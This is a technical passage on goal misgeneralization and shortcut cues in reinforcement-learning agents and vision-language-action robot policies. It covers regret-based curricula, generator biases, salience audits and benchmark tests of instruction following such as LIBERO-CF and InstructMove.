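In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization. The estimate depends on the best return the agent has ever achieved in a level. If the agent once reached the cheese by chance and now runs past it, the estimate is correctly high. But if the agent has never achieved a high return in a level, the estimate is low even when a better policy could do well.

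This seems to have happened with the chests. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, which the agent is unlikely to open quickly by chance, so the program underrated these levels and filled its buffer with others. ACCEL's editing helps when the estimate is accurate, but here it may have produced more of the wrong levels.

Exact regret is rarely practical to compute. Even in this small game, the team's program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. *TRACED* (2025) notes that computing true regret is infeasible in complex domains and proposes a refined approximation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Its new estimate does better, and combining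 it with a generator that receives more frequent feedback gives the best results.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in the level, so it favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. But this score could miss a proxy goal. If an agent always runs past a moved coin, $p$ is 0 and the level scores 0, the same as a level the agent has mastered. If the agent hits the coin by accident one time in ten, the score is 0.09, and the level has some chance of selection.

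### What the generator and the reward have to supply

The theorem about minimax regret covers only levels that the generator or its edits can produce. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner and edits never move it out, no selection rule can find a level that separates the cheese from the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to move the cheese anywhere, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even though the original generator always put the cheese in the corner.

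The reward must also be correct in the exceptional levels. Suppose the code counts success as reaching the end of the level. This works when the coin is there, but when the coin has been moved, it rewards the proxy, and an agent that goes to the coin appears to have high regret. Selection would then train the agent away from the coin. Reward code needs the most careful checking in unusual levels, where people are least likely to have tried it.

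A designer who knows the pattern often doesn't need regret-based selection, because the generator can draw the position at random in every level. In the corner maze, the random position will still sometimes be the corner. But a set of only exceptions can have its own pattern. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did poorly in the usual levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. The numbers of keys and chests should therefore vary independently, instead of switching between two fixed combinations. Regret-based selection is more useful for patterns the designer hasn't noticed, provided the generator sometimes breaks them.

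The timing of the exceptions may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them further on a second shape. After the second stage, the agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when it played no part in the new goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other features. This suggests mixing in distinguishing levels from the beginning rather than adding them once the agent is competent. It isn't a direct test, though, because the second stage contained only the new goal object and never penalized the agent for pursuing the old one.

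### Levels that come with a stated task

When the agent also receives a goal input, the program has to select pairs of levels and tasks. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATLAS, which applies PLR and ACCEL to these pairs. The levels are grids with up to six rooms, and a typical task is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". The agent receives the task as a small diagram of the steps and earns a reward only when it completes the last one.

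When levels and tasks were drawn independently, only 2.7% of pairs were solvable, often because the task referred to an object missing from the level. Agents trained with plain randomization learned almost nothing from these pairs, while the regret-based methods found the solvable ones and did far better. Drawing the level first and building the task from its objects raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Agents trained with plain randomization then solved about 91.6% of test problems, the same as with the regret-based methods. Drawing the layout before the goal, recommended earlier to keep the task uncertain, therefore also removed most of the advantage of the more complicated selection methods.

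Discarding unsolvable pairs does no more harm than the impossible tasks discussed earlier. If the generator draws level and task independently, tasks that were equally likely at first remain equally likely among those that a level allows. Ranking by regret does change the proportions. At the left table from the opening example, an agent that always fetches the mug has no regret when people ask for the mug and a regret of 1 when they ask for the bowl, so the program would replay the requests for the bowl. This is useful at first, but if the program replays nothing else, the agent can learn to always fetch the bowl at that table and still ignore the request. Requests for the mug then have a regret of 1, and the program has to replay those instead. Only a policy that uses the request has zero regret in both cases, but if the program adjusts slowly, the agent could keep switching between the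 two habits.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how many problems agents solved, which is only indirect evidence of whether the agents used their task input. An agent that ignored its task input would struggle to complete long sequences in the right order, but it could complete a simple "go to" task by accident while moving through the rooms, because visiting the wrong object usually carries no penalty. Some of ATLAS's edits change the task but not the level, which creates a contrast set. By default, however, ACCEL applies 7 to 10 edits in a row to the level and the task, so most edited pairs probably differ from the original in both. Restricting ACCEL to one edit at a time lowered performance by about 40%.

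Ambiguous goal inputs can also make regret a poor guide. Suppose two episodes look identical, each with two red mugs and the instruction to fetch "the red mug", but the reward depends on a different mug in each. A policy that picks the right mug in one episode fails in the other, so its average regret is at least one half, however long it trains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this irreducible regret and show that it weakens their guarantee. The program would keep replaying such pairs even though the agent can't learn anything from them. The generator should check that each instruction fits only one object before it scores the pair. The designer should also repeat the tally of tasks per layout type on the pairs that the agent actually trains on, since the buffer can be unbalanced even when the generator isn't.

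## Cues that the generator leaves behind

Even when tasks are balanced across layout types, other cues in the scene can still reveal the target. The generator may place the target nearer the middle than the other objects, make it larger in the camera image, or surround it with objects chosen to resemble it. Once the robot moves, the direction of its arm also reveals the target. Contrast sets keep the first three cues from revealing the task, but many generators don't build them, and later filtering can leave them incomplete.

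### Placing the target first

Suppose a generator puts a mug and a bowl into a row of five slots. It first picks which object the robot should fetch, with equal probability, and puts this target in a random slot. Then it draws a slot for the other object, the distractor, and redraws only the distractor's slot until it is neither the target's slot nor adjacent to it.

The target takes the middle slot in 20% of scenes. The distractor can take it only when the target stands at one end, which happens in 40% of scenes, and then it has one chance in three. That makes 13.3%. An object in the middle is therefore the target with probability

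$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.133}=0.6.$$

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stands here | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Distractor stands here | 26.7% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Chance that an object here is the target | 43% | 55% | 60% | 55% | 43% |

The target tends to be nearer the middle than the distractor because a target in an inner slot blocks the slots on both sides, which makes the distractor more likely to land further out, while the target's own placement is unrestricted. The usual counts do not reveal this bias, since the mug and the bowl are each the target half the time and the target uses all slots equally. A robot that ignored its instruction and took whichever object was nearer the middle would succeed in 56.7% of episodes instead of 50%.

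To remove the cue, the generator can place both objects before picking the target by coin toss. An object in the middle is then the target half the time, whichever one the generator placed first. The generator should also shuffle the order in which it places the mug and the bowl. If it always placed the mug first, the mug would be in the middle more often than the bowl, and the object's name would be a weak cue to its position. Redrawing both objects after a conflict also works, because it makes all 12 permitted arrangements of target and distractor equally likely.

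The auditor can check for this cue by tabulating the target's position relative to the other objects in its scene, such as leftmost or nearest the middle. In the example, only a third of scenes have an object in the middle slot, so detecting the 60% share reliably takes roughly 600 scenes.

### The position audit of RoboTwin-IF

RoboTwin-IF avoids the placement-order problem by solving each layout once for all of its goals. Ji and colleagues also checked the position of the object to be moved. Neither the leftmost nor the rightmost position accounts for more than 43% of goal variants, and no reachability zone (a region defined by what the arms can reach) accounts for more than 44%.

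Whether 43% is high depends on the number of objects. A randomly chosen target is leftmost in half of scenes with two objects, a third of scenes with three and a quarter of scenes with four. If about 60% of scenes had two objects and the rest had three, chance would give 43%. If all had three, 43% would be clearly above the 33% expected by chance. Three equally used zones would each hold a third of the targets, but the zones may differ in size. The caps rule out a large bias towards one side. A more precise audit would compare each share with the average of $1/n$ over the scenes, where $n$ is the number of objects in a scene.

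The audit belongs to the layout stage and counts goal variants, so it apparently came before the generator's physical tests. Those tests accept tasks one at a time, so they can reintroduce a position cue. Suppose each scene has two objects, with one task targeting each, and the scripted expert passes 40% of tasks that target the more central object and 25% of those that target the outer one. The more central object is then the target in 62% of accepted tasks. Among scenes that keep only one task, the share is two thirds if the two tasks pass independently. Keeping only scenes in which both tasks pass returns the share to 50%. The auditor should therefore repeat the position tally on the accepted tasks.

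### Objects that attract the robot

An agent may also prefer a salient object, one that stands out through its size, colour, position or familiarity. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three VLAs on a coffee-making task in which they had to choose between two objects. Some instructions identified the object by position ("top" or "bottom") and others by colour. The test combined instructions and layouts in new ways, but training had included all the objects and locations, so the test required no new movements. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object.

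| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (at the top) | "Blue" (at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Being-H0.5 often defaulted to the top object, but the instruction still had some influence. The model took the top object in 100% of attempts when asked for it and in at most 70% when asked for the bottom one.

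GR00T-N1.6 made a different mistake. It was right 5% of the time, while picking at random would be right half the time, so it nearly always did the opposite of what the colour called for. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the model still moved down when the red object was at the top. This is the instruction shortcut, and it has little to do with which object stands out. π0.5 often stopped early, perhaps because the movement it remembered conflicted with the image.

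The two mistakes need different fixes. For Being-H0.5, the training instructions should target the lower object as often as the upper one in the same scene. GR00T-N1.6 needs scenes with the positions of the red and blue objects swapped.

An object's size can have a similar effect. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square in random places, with the colour of each shape indicating the class. When both colours were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger shape, and this preference grew with the difference in size. When the larger shape was four times as available as the smaller, the network relied on it more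 than an ideal classifier would, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In experiments with abstract features, the bias towards the more available cue grew with network depth and was small in linear models.

Mutual information measures only how predictive a cue is. The placement-order cue in the example provides just 0.02 bits, but a cue of that strength could matter more if it concerned a large object close to the camera. Low availability might also explain why the painted squares in Xie and Alanwar's experiment had so little effect.

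To audit salience, the designer can rank the objects in each scene by their area in the camera image, their contrast with the background and their height in the picture. With $n$ objects per scene, the target should hold each rank in about $1/n$ of the scenes. If large objects are the target too often, the generator should make each graspable object in a scene the target equally often, or vary the objects' sizes independently of the task.

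### Colour and shape in mazes

Even when its position is random, a goal object has several features that an agent could learn to pursue. Besides the corner mazes, Langosco and colleagues built mazes in which the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 episodes where it could reach the gem without passing through the red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never separated colour from shape, so either choice was consistent with it.

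*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) varied this test with yellow, red and white training lines and with black, grey and textured backgrounds. One comparison sets red, yellow and white lines against a white gem. Red shares one colour channel with white, yellow shares two and white shares all three, so the comparison can distinguish a preference for a named colour from a response to overlapping channels.

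Brown and Young, by contrast, found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour. Their agents trained to reach one coloured shape in random mazes and then chose between pairs of objects they had not seen together. Crosses were the most salient feature and black the least. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used. Each agent had only one training seed, but the finding covers 12 training goals, whereas the 89% comes from one pairing of a line and a gem. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will always favour colour or always favour shape.

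Brown and Young also offer a formula for how far a learned preference carries over to other objects. In its simplest form, each feature $f$ has a salience $s_f$, and training on a goal with features $G$ gives an object with features $X$ the relative value

$$V(X)=\frac{\sum_{f\in X\cap G}s_f^2}{\sum_{f\in G}s_f^2}.$$

Small differences in salience can produce strong preferences. If shape is twice as salient as colour, for example, an object with the right shape but the wrong colour has a value of 4/5, while one with the right colour but the wrong shape has a value of 1/5.

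The agents chose consistently enough that scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. A designer can test an agent on such pairs, find the features it favours, and add scenes in which those features point to the wrong object. To train an agent to seek the yellow line, for example, the designer would add a yellow gem and a red line to the training mazes and reward only the yellow line.

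### Distractors that give the target away

An agent needs every word of an instruction only if the scene contains other objects that match part of it. *ReaSCAN* (Wu et al., 2021) found that such objects were often missing from gSCAN, an older benchmark in which an agent in a grid world follows commands such as "walk to the red square cautiously". One gSCAN test checks whether a model can combine two familiar words by using "yellow square", a phrase that never occurs in training. The agent needed both words in only 62.7% of the test's examples. Colour alone identified the target in 25.2%, and shape alone in 10.6%.

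The distractors also depended on the command. A command that mentioned just "the circle" came with one distractor and longer commands came with many, so the number of objects was a clue to the kind of command. If the command named a small blue circle, the scene always contained a big blue one, and no other distractor was a blue circle. Someone who saw two objects that differed only in size could guess that one of them was the target.

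ReaSCAN adds distractors that could be mistaken for the target. Its longest commands describe an object by two relations, such as being in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle. Some distractors satisfy only one of the relations. Others would be the target if one attribute changed or if two objects in the command swapped attributes. A program checks that exactly one object fits the whole command.

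| Model | Competing distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| M-LSTM (convolutional and recurrent) | 52.8% | 89.8% |
| GCN-LSTM (graph-based) | 96.9% | 98.0% |

The figures give the share of two-relation commands that each model carried out exactly. Because Wu and colleagues trained and tested separate models for each kind of distractor, the results show that random distractors make the task easier for the weaker model, but not that training with competing distractors improves how a model reads commands. M-LSTM's score with competing distractors also varied widely between its three runs (standard deviation 14.6 points).

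Competing distractors can reveal which object is the target. Suppose the generator chooses a red mug as the target and adds a blue mug and a red bowl, so that the robot needs both words of "red mug" to identify it. The target shares its shape with one distractor and its colour with the other, while the distractors share neither with each other. A robot could therefore find the target in every such scene without an instruction, by picking the object that resembles both of the others.

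Adding a blue bowl removes this cue. Each of the four objects now shares its colour with one other object and its noun with another, and any of them can be the target. A robot that ignores the instruction succeeds a quarter of the time, and one that uses only the colour or only the noun succeeds half the time. ReaSCAN's generator also starts from the command and builds the scene around it, so its scenes may contain cues like the one in the three-object example.

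Two checks cover these problems. An auditor can train a classifier to pick the target from the list of objects without the instruction, then compare its accuracy with chance, which is $1/n$ for $n$ objects. They can also delete one descriptive word at a time from the instruction and count the objects that still fit. If only one fits, the deleted word was redundant in that scene.

### Clues in the arm's motion

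Even in a contrast set, a policy can infer the task from later frames, because the arm moves towards the mug in one episode and towards the bowl in the other.

The chain rule of information shows how little of the training signal depends on the instruction. Let $s_1$ be the first scene and $a_1,\dots,a_N$ the demonstrator's actions. If each later scene follows from the first scene and the actions so far, then

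$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}I(a_t;g\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})=I(a_1,\dots,a_N;g\mid s_1)\le H(T\mid s_1).$$

With two equally likely tasks, the instruction contributes at most 1 bit to an episode of any length. In the 25 picking scenes that Ji and colleagues used for testing, demonstrations last 8.3 seconds on average, or about 208 frames at 25 frames per second, so the instruction adds less than 0.005 bits per frame on average. If the arm's direction makes the target clear after one second, the policy needs the instruction for only 12% of the frames. The calculation assumes that the policy can infer what the arm has done so far, which the images and joint readings usually show.

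Inferring the task from the arm's direction works during training because the demonstrator has already chosen the right object. During deployment, the robot's own first movements set that direction. If the arm drifts towards the mug, the following frames look like the middle of a mug demonstration, and the policy may go on to fetch the mug whatever the instruction was.

To find when this cue appears, the auditor can train the classifier from the earlier audit on later frames, for example at every half second. The classifier should perform at chance on the first frame, and the time it becomes accurate shows when the instruction stops being necessary. To test a trained policy, the designer can start the arm partway to the mug and ask for the bowl.

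One fix is to give more weight to the frames in which the tasks still look alike, as InfraVLA does by oversampling them. In a simulator, the designer can address the problem more directly by saving states from the middle of a mug demonstration, changing the instruction to ask for the bowl, and recording new demonstrations from there. This extends the contrast set to later frames. Removing the joint readings from the policy's input would help less, because the arm is still visible in the camera images.

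In multi-step tasks, the objects that remain can reveal what comes next. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* includes a food-packing task in which every training sequence began with a burger, followed by either fries or a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, the models tended to start with the burger anyway. They had also learned to move on to the fries when one burger was left, so they skipped the burger if an episode began with only one.

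Ji and colleagues tested a similar cue on a real robot that places toy vegetables in slots. The recordings used fixed sets of pieces in fixed orders, so the remaining pieces largely determined the next one. When the team asked for a random piece, two of three world action models failed in all 10 trials and the third succeeded in 2. After further training with the kind of image labels described earlier, the models succeeded in 10, 10 and 6 trials.

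To check whether the remaining objects predict the next step, the designer can tabulate the next steps against those objects. If a set of objects nearly always leads to the same step, the designer can vary the order of the steps and the number of objects at the start, or begin some episodes with part of the task already done.

### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

These repairs work on one cue at a time, which research on image classifiers suggests can backfire. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* trained networks to sort cars into urban and country types. The background matched the type of car in 95% of training images, as did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the usual mixture of images to images where one or both cues did not match the car.

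| Training data | Background misleads | Second object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by second object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing by background more than tripled the accuracy lost to a misleading object, and balancing by object almost quadrupled the accuracy lost to a misleading background. The paper describes this as amplifying the other shortcut. Balancing by both cues reduced both losses but lowered accuracy on the usual mixture from 97.6% to 71.1%. This method discards images until all groups are the same size. Both cues were misleading in only 0.25% of images, so about 1% of the data would have remained.

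*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives another explanation for the larger losses. In a simple linear model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the score of the answer it points to. Suppose the instruction contributes 2 points, the camera view 3 and the target's position 3. The robot follows the instruction when the total is positive.

| What points to the wrong object | Total with both cues | Total without the camera cue |
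|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Camera view | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Position | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Removing the camera cue makes the robot fail when only the position is misleading. The position still counts for 3 points, but the camera view no longer compensates for it. However, the worst case improves from −4 to −1.

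This account makes two predictions about the car data. First, after balancing by one cue, the loss should be the same whether or not that cue also misleads. The losses are nearly equal, at 36.4 and 35.8 points after balancing by background and 60.2 and 62.4 points after balancing by the second object. Second, the worst-case loss should be no larger than before balancing, and it fell from about 69 points to 36 and 62 points, respectively. Most of the apparent amplification could therefore come from cues that the networks already used, although the figures also allow for some real amplification.

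Alavi tested the account on bird photographs in which the background and a watermark both predicted the type of bird. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with only a misleading watermark, but raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both cues raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%. In a second experiment, networks sorted cats from dogs in images with four added cues. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction.

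Some interventions strengthen a shortcut. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, reduced the drop in accuracy from a misleading second object in the car data to 4.8 points but raised the drop from a misleading background to 45. Accuracy with both cues misleading fell from 28.4% to 10.1%, so CutMix did more than reveal an existing reliance on the background. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* also reports that changing the texture of ImageNet photographs increased reliance on a watermark that occurs in many pictures of cartons. The gain in carton accuracy from adding a watermark rose from 30 to 36 points, but this evidence is thin because the class has only 50 validation images and the difference is three pictures.

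### New cues and cues that were hidden

A cue that appears after a repair may be new, or it may have been in the data already. Placing the target first creates a cue that a random layout wouldn't have. The three-object distractor set and the mixture of real and generated views described earlier also create such cues. But if the camera view and the target's position both predicted the task from the start, randomizing the camera only makes the effect of position easier to see.

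The designer can distinguish these cases by computing the mutual information between the cue and the task in the old and new training data. If it was zero before and is positive now, the new generator created the cue and should be corrected. If it was already positive, the designer should compare the old and new agents when every known cue is misleading. If the new agent does worse, this suggests that the change strengthened a shortcut or weakened the agent's use of the goal. If it does better, this suggests that the cue had been hidden, and undoing the repair would only hide it again.

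Testing one cue at a time can miss cues when several indicate the same answer. In another of Alavi's experiments, the images contained eight such cues. Changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still indicated the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five training runs, while a test that measured the change in the network's score found all eight cues. For a robot, the equivalent is to record how the predicted movement shifts when one cue changes, even if the robot still reaches for the same object.

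Partial randomization weakens a cue without removing it. In Alavi's model, a cue that is right with probability $\rho$ has a weight of $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, so a cue that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94. If the generator randomizes that cue in half the scenes, it is right 72.5% of the time and its weight falls to 0.97. The designer can leave some cues in place as long as the goal input outweighs all of them combined.

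The same formula shows that faulty instructions do harm by reducing the weight of the goal input. In the bird experiment, Alavi randomized only the background and then replaced the bird in 5% of the images with one of the other type, without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, as the network relied more on the watermark. A generator could strengthen a leftover cue in the same way if its instructions sometimes name the wrong object or fit two objects.

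Ji and colleagues found signs of a similar competition inside a robot policy. They compared OpenWAM's internal activations for the same image under two instructions, and separated a component that follows the instruction from one associated with the object the policy habitually targets. When instructions in LIBERO scenes requested a different object, the policy succeeded in 3.8% of episodes. Amplifying the instruction component raised this to 53.0% without retraining, and shifting the habitual component to the requested object raised it to 50.8%.

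Training with labels for the requested object worked mainly by strengthening the instruction component, which grew from 3.4 to 14.1 in the layer examined. The habitual component fell only from 26.1 to 22.9, so the old preference remained and might decide the outcome again when an instruction is vague or unfamiliar.

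## Testing whether the trained agent follows its goal

Test scenes that pair each layout with its usual task won't reveal a preference that survives training, such as OpenWAM's habitual component. The tester has to change an episode so that the familiar movement becomes wrong, which many robustness tests don't do. Chen and colleagues' standard UR5e policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when they reworded the instructions, but in only 4 of 20 when they swapped the objects' positions. The old movement still works after a rewording, so success in that test is weak evidence that the robot can choose a different one.

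### Five changes to an episode

The test starts from ordinary episodes, which the agent should mostly complete, and makes one change at a time:

1. Keep the scene and ask for another object within reach.
2. Keep the instruction and swap the target with another object.
3. Put the target in a region where it never stood in training, although other objects did.
4. Keep the scene and leave the instruction empty.
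5. Keep the scene and ask for an object that isn't there.

| Change | Agent that follows its goal | Agent that infers the task from the scene | Agent that recalls a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another object requested | Goes to the requested object | Goes to the scene's usual target | Goes to the requested object's training place |
| Target moved | Goes to the target | Goes to the target's old place | Goes to the target's old place |
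| Held-out pairing | Goes to the target | Goes wherever the layout suggests | Goes to a region where the target stood in training |
| Empty instruction | Stays still | Does the scene's usual task | Makes some default movement |
| Absent object | Stays still | Does the scene's usual task | Goes to the absent object's training place |

Changing the instruction and moving the target are informative only together. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 was given the instruction of a different training task in the same LIBERO-Goal scene, it completed that task in 96% of episodes. But Chen and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 completed only 2% of LIBERO-Goal episodes after a position swap. Every object in that suite normally stands where it stood in training, so a robot can pass the instruction test by recalling places,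 without looking for the objects.

The held-out pairings test whether the agent has only learned several places for each object. SmolVLA failed this test in the placement study by Emukpere and colleagues.

In the last two rows, the agent should stay still, but ordinary demonstrations never teach it to do so. An agent can therefore follow every valid instruction correctly and still fail both tests.

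### What to record in each episode

The first object the gripper closes on is the most direct record of what the agent chose. Counting any contact is more lenient, because a robot can touch one object on the way to another. The two measures can be compared on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark where Fang and colleagues assign new, feasible requests to familiar LIBERO scenes. They count an episode as grounded if the gripper touches the requested object at any point. Zhang and colleagues also tested π0.5, on three of the four suites, but counted only first closures.

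| LIBERO-CF suite | Requested object touched | Requested object closed on first | Success, Fang and colleagues | Success, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 39.3% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 24.7% |
| Object | 11.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Objects absent from fine-tuning | 20.7% | 15.5% | 6.9% | 6.5% |

The success rates are nearly equal, so the lower first-closure figures probably come from the stricter measure rather than a difference between the runs. A single episode can count as contact with two objects. In the Spatial suite, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the scene's usual target in 37.1%, which adds up to more than 100%.

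The tester should also check whether the robot completed any other goal in the scene. Jang and colleagues checked the success conditions of all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks after every step. When π0.5 received an empty instruction, it completed the task the scene file was made for in 9% of episodes. Ordinary scoring would count the other 91% as failures without showing whether the robot had completed a different task. Across all episodes, it completed one of the ten tasks 94% of the time, most often putting the bowl on the plate.

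Finally, reaching the right object and completing the task need separate scores, because a robot may choose correctly and then drop the object, or skillfully carry out the wrong task. High success in unchanged scenes doesn't show that a policy follows instructions, since the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions came within about three points of the one trained with them. Low success is ambiguous too, because a robot may understand the request but fail to carry it out. In one test described below, GR00T N1.7 reached the right object in 76% of episodes but lifted it in only 7%.

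### New requests in familiar scenes

LIBERO-CF has 50 tasks. In some, the target is an object that was only background in training. Others require a long sequence with a new target, and others add objects that were absent from fine-tuning. For each episode, Fang and colleagues record whether the robot did the instructed task and whether it did the scene's original training task.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a narrower change in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept LIBERO-Object scenes fixed and replaced the target's name with the name of each other object in the scene. The basket and the kind of movement stayed the same. They tested two VLAs and two world action models, and repeated the test with the VLAs in six real scenes. They recorded whether the robot committed to approaching or handling an object, rather than whether it made contact.

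| Test | Model | Requested object touched or approached | Usual target touched or approached | Request completed | Usual task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| LIBERO-CF | π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| LIBERO-CF | π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
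| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

GR00T N1.7 thus carried out 96% of changed requests in LIBERO-Goal and almost none in LIBERO-Object. The two teams used different checkpoints, but one would expect this contrast from the training scenes, because ten tasks share each Goal layout, while in the Object suite the layout identifies the task. Jang and colleagues note that Xie and Alanwar found the same contrast in OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 97% of swapped requests on Goal and ignored them on Object.

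Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the classifiers identified the requested object almost perfectly. But the activations came from the instruction tokens, so this result mostly shows that the models retained the object's name. It is little evidence of whether they had found the object in the image.

Fang and colleagues also removed the usual target from the Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests. Averaged over the three models, contact with the requested object rose from 39% to 64% and success from 20% to 40%. The arm had evidently been going to the usual target instead of the requested object, although having one fewer object on the table also makes it more likely to choose correctly by chance.

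LangGap groups failures by which part of the instruction changes. Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on LIBERO's 40 usual tasks and on 59 new ones in the same scenes, with 20 episodes per task. Success was 93.8% on the usual tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Among the new tasks, success was 29% when they changed the object, 32% when they asked for a drawer to be opened, and 11% when they asked for the other of two identical bowls by describing its position. When they changed the destination, the robot succeeded in none of 260 episodes.

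LangGap concludes that π0.5 almost completely ignores where it is told to put things. The paper records only success, so the 0% success rate when the destination changes could include failed attempts to reach the new destination. But the conclusion fits the videos that Chen and colleagues labelled, in which π0.5 nearly always completed the original placement after such a change. LangGap's results for other models are harder to interpret. Its version of π0 completed only 48% of the usual tasks, compared with 94% in the tests by Fang and colleagues, so its 9% success rate on new tasks may partly reflect poor control.

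Results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object differ between studies. It completed 38% of LangGap's new requests but only 11.5% of those in Jiang and colleagues' test. Jiang and colleagues also saw it head for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of trials, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that its gripper first closed mostly where the requested object had been during training.

Checkpoints may differ, and so do the pairs of scene and request used to test them. If the requested object is where it was in its own training task, a robot that goes to remembered locations will succeed. If the scene's usual target is there instead, the robot will grasp that, and an observer will wrongly conclude that it followed the scene. A tester can avoid both errors by choosing pairs in which the requested object's current location, its training location and the usual target's location are all far apart.

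### Scenes with several feasible goals

The InstructMove benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues released in August 2026, builds new scenes with at least two feasible goals, only one of which fits the instruction. Its picking tasks come in three kinds:

- Category: a target and five objects of other categories.
- Attribute: a target and two objects of the same category that differ in properties such as colour, size or material.
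- Spatial: a target, a second object of the same category, and a reference object. The instruction might ask for the mug to the left of the box.

In a fourth kind of task, the robot must pick up one of several objects and put it in one of several places. In picking tasks, the robot earns half a point for coming within a set distance of the right object and another half for lifting it.

The two-goal rule helps detect guessing, but a policy that guesses can still score. A policy that ignores the instruction and always takes the most salient object gets full credit whenever that object is the target. If targets are balanced, this happens in a sixth of category scenes, a third of attribute scenes and half of spatial scenes. The table compares these rates with the results of four models, each fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task and tested in 100 episodes.

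| Task | Reach expected from guessing | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, reached | 17% | 34% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| Category, lifted | | 4% | 57% | 17% | 10% |
| Attribute, reached | 33% | 44% | 81% | 76% | 69% |
| Attribute, lifted | | 5% | 62% | 7% | 17% |
| Spatial, reached | 50% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| Spatial, lifted | | 2% | 15% | 1% | 2% |

On the spatial task, none of the four models did clearly better than chance (50%) at reaching the right object. A policy that ignored the instruction, always grasped the more salient object and never dropped it would score 0.5 on that task, while the best model scored 0.30. On the other two tasks, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 did far better than chance. The comparison with chance is rough, because a robot that passes close to several objects can get credit for reaching more than one, and a robot that reaches none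 scores below chance.

Zhao and colleagues then took 100 category scenes with object models that π0.5 had not seen in training and ran each scene under five instructions.

| Instruction | Reached | Lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Names the original target | 74% (target) | 48% (target) |
| Names another visible object | 72% (that object) | 53% (that object) |
| Says only "object" | 100% (any object) | 66% (any object) |
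| Empty | 100% (any object) | 64% (any object) |
| Names an absent object | 99% (any object) | 66% (any object) |

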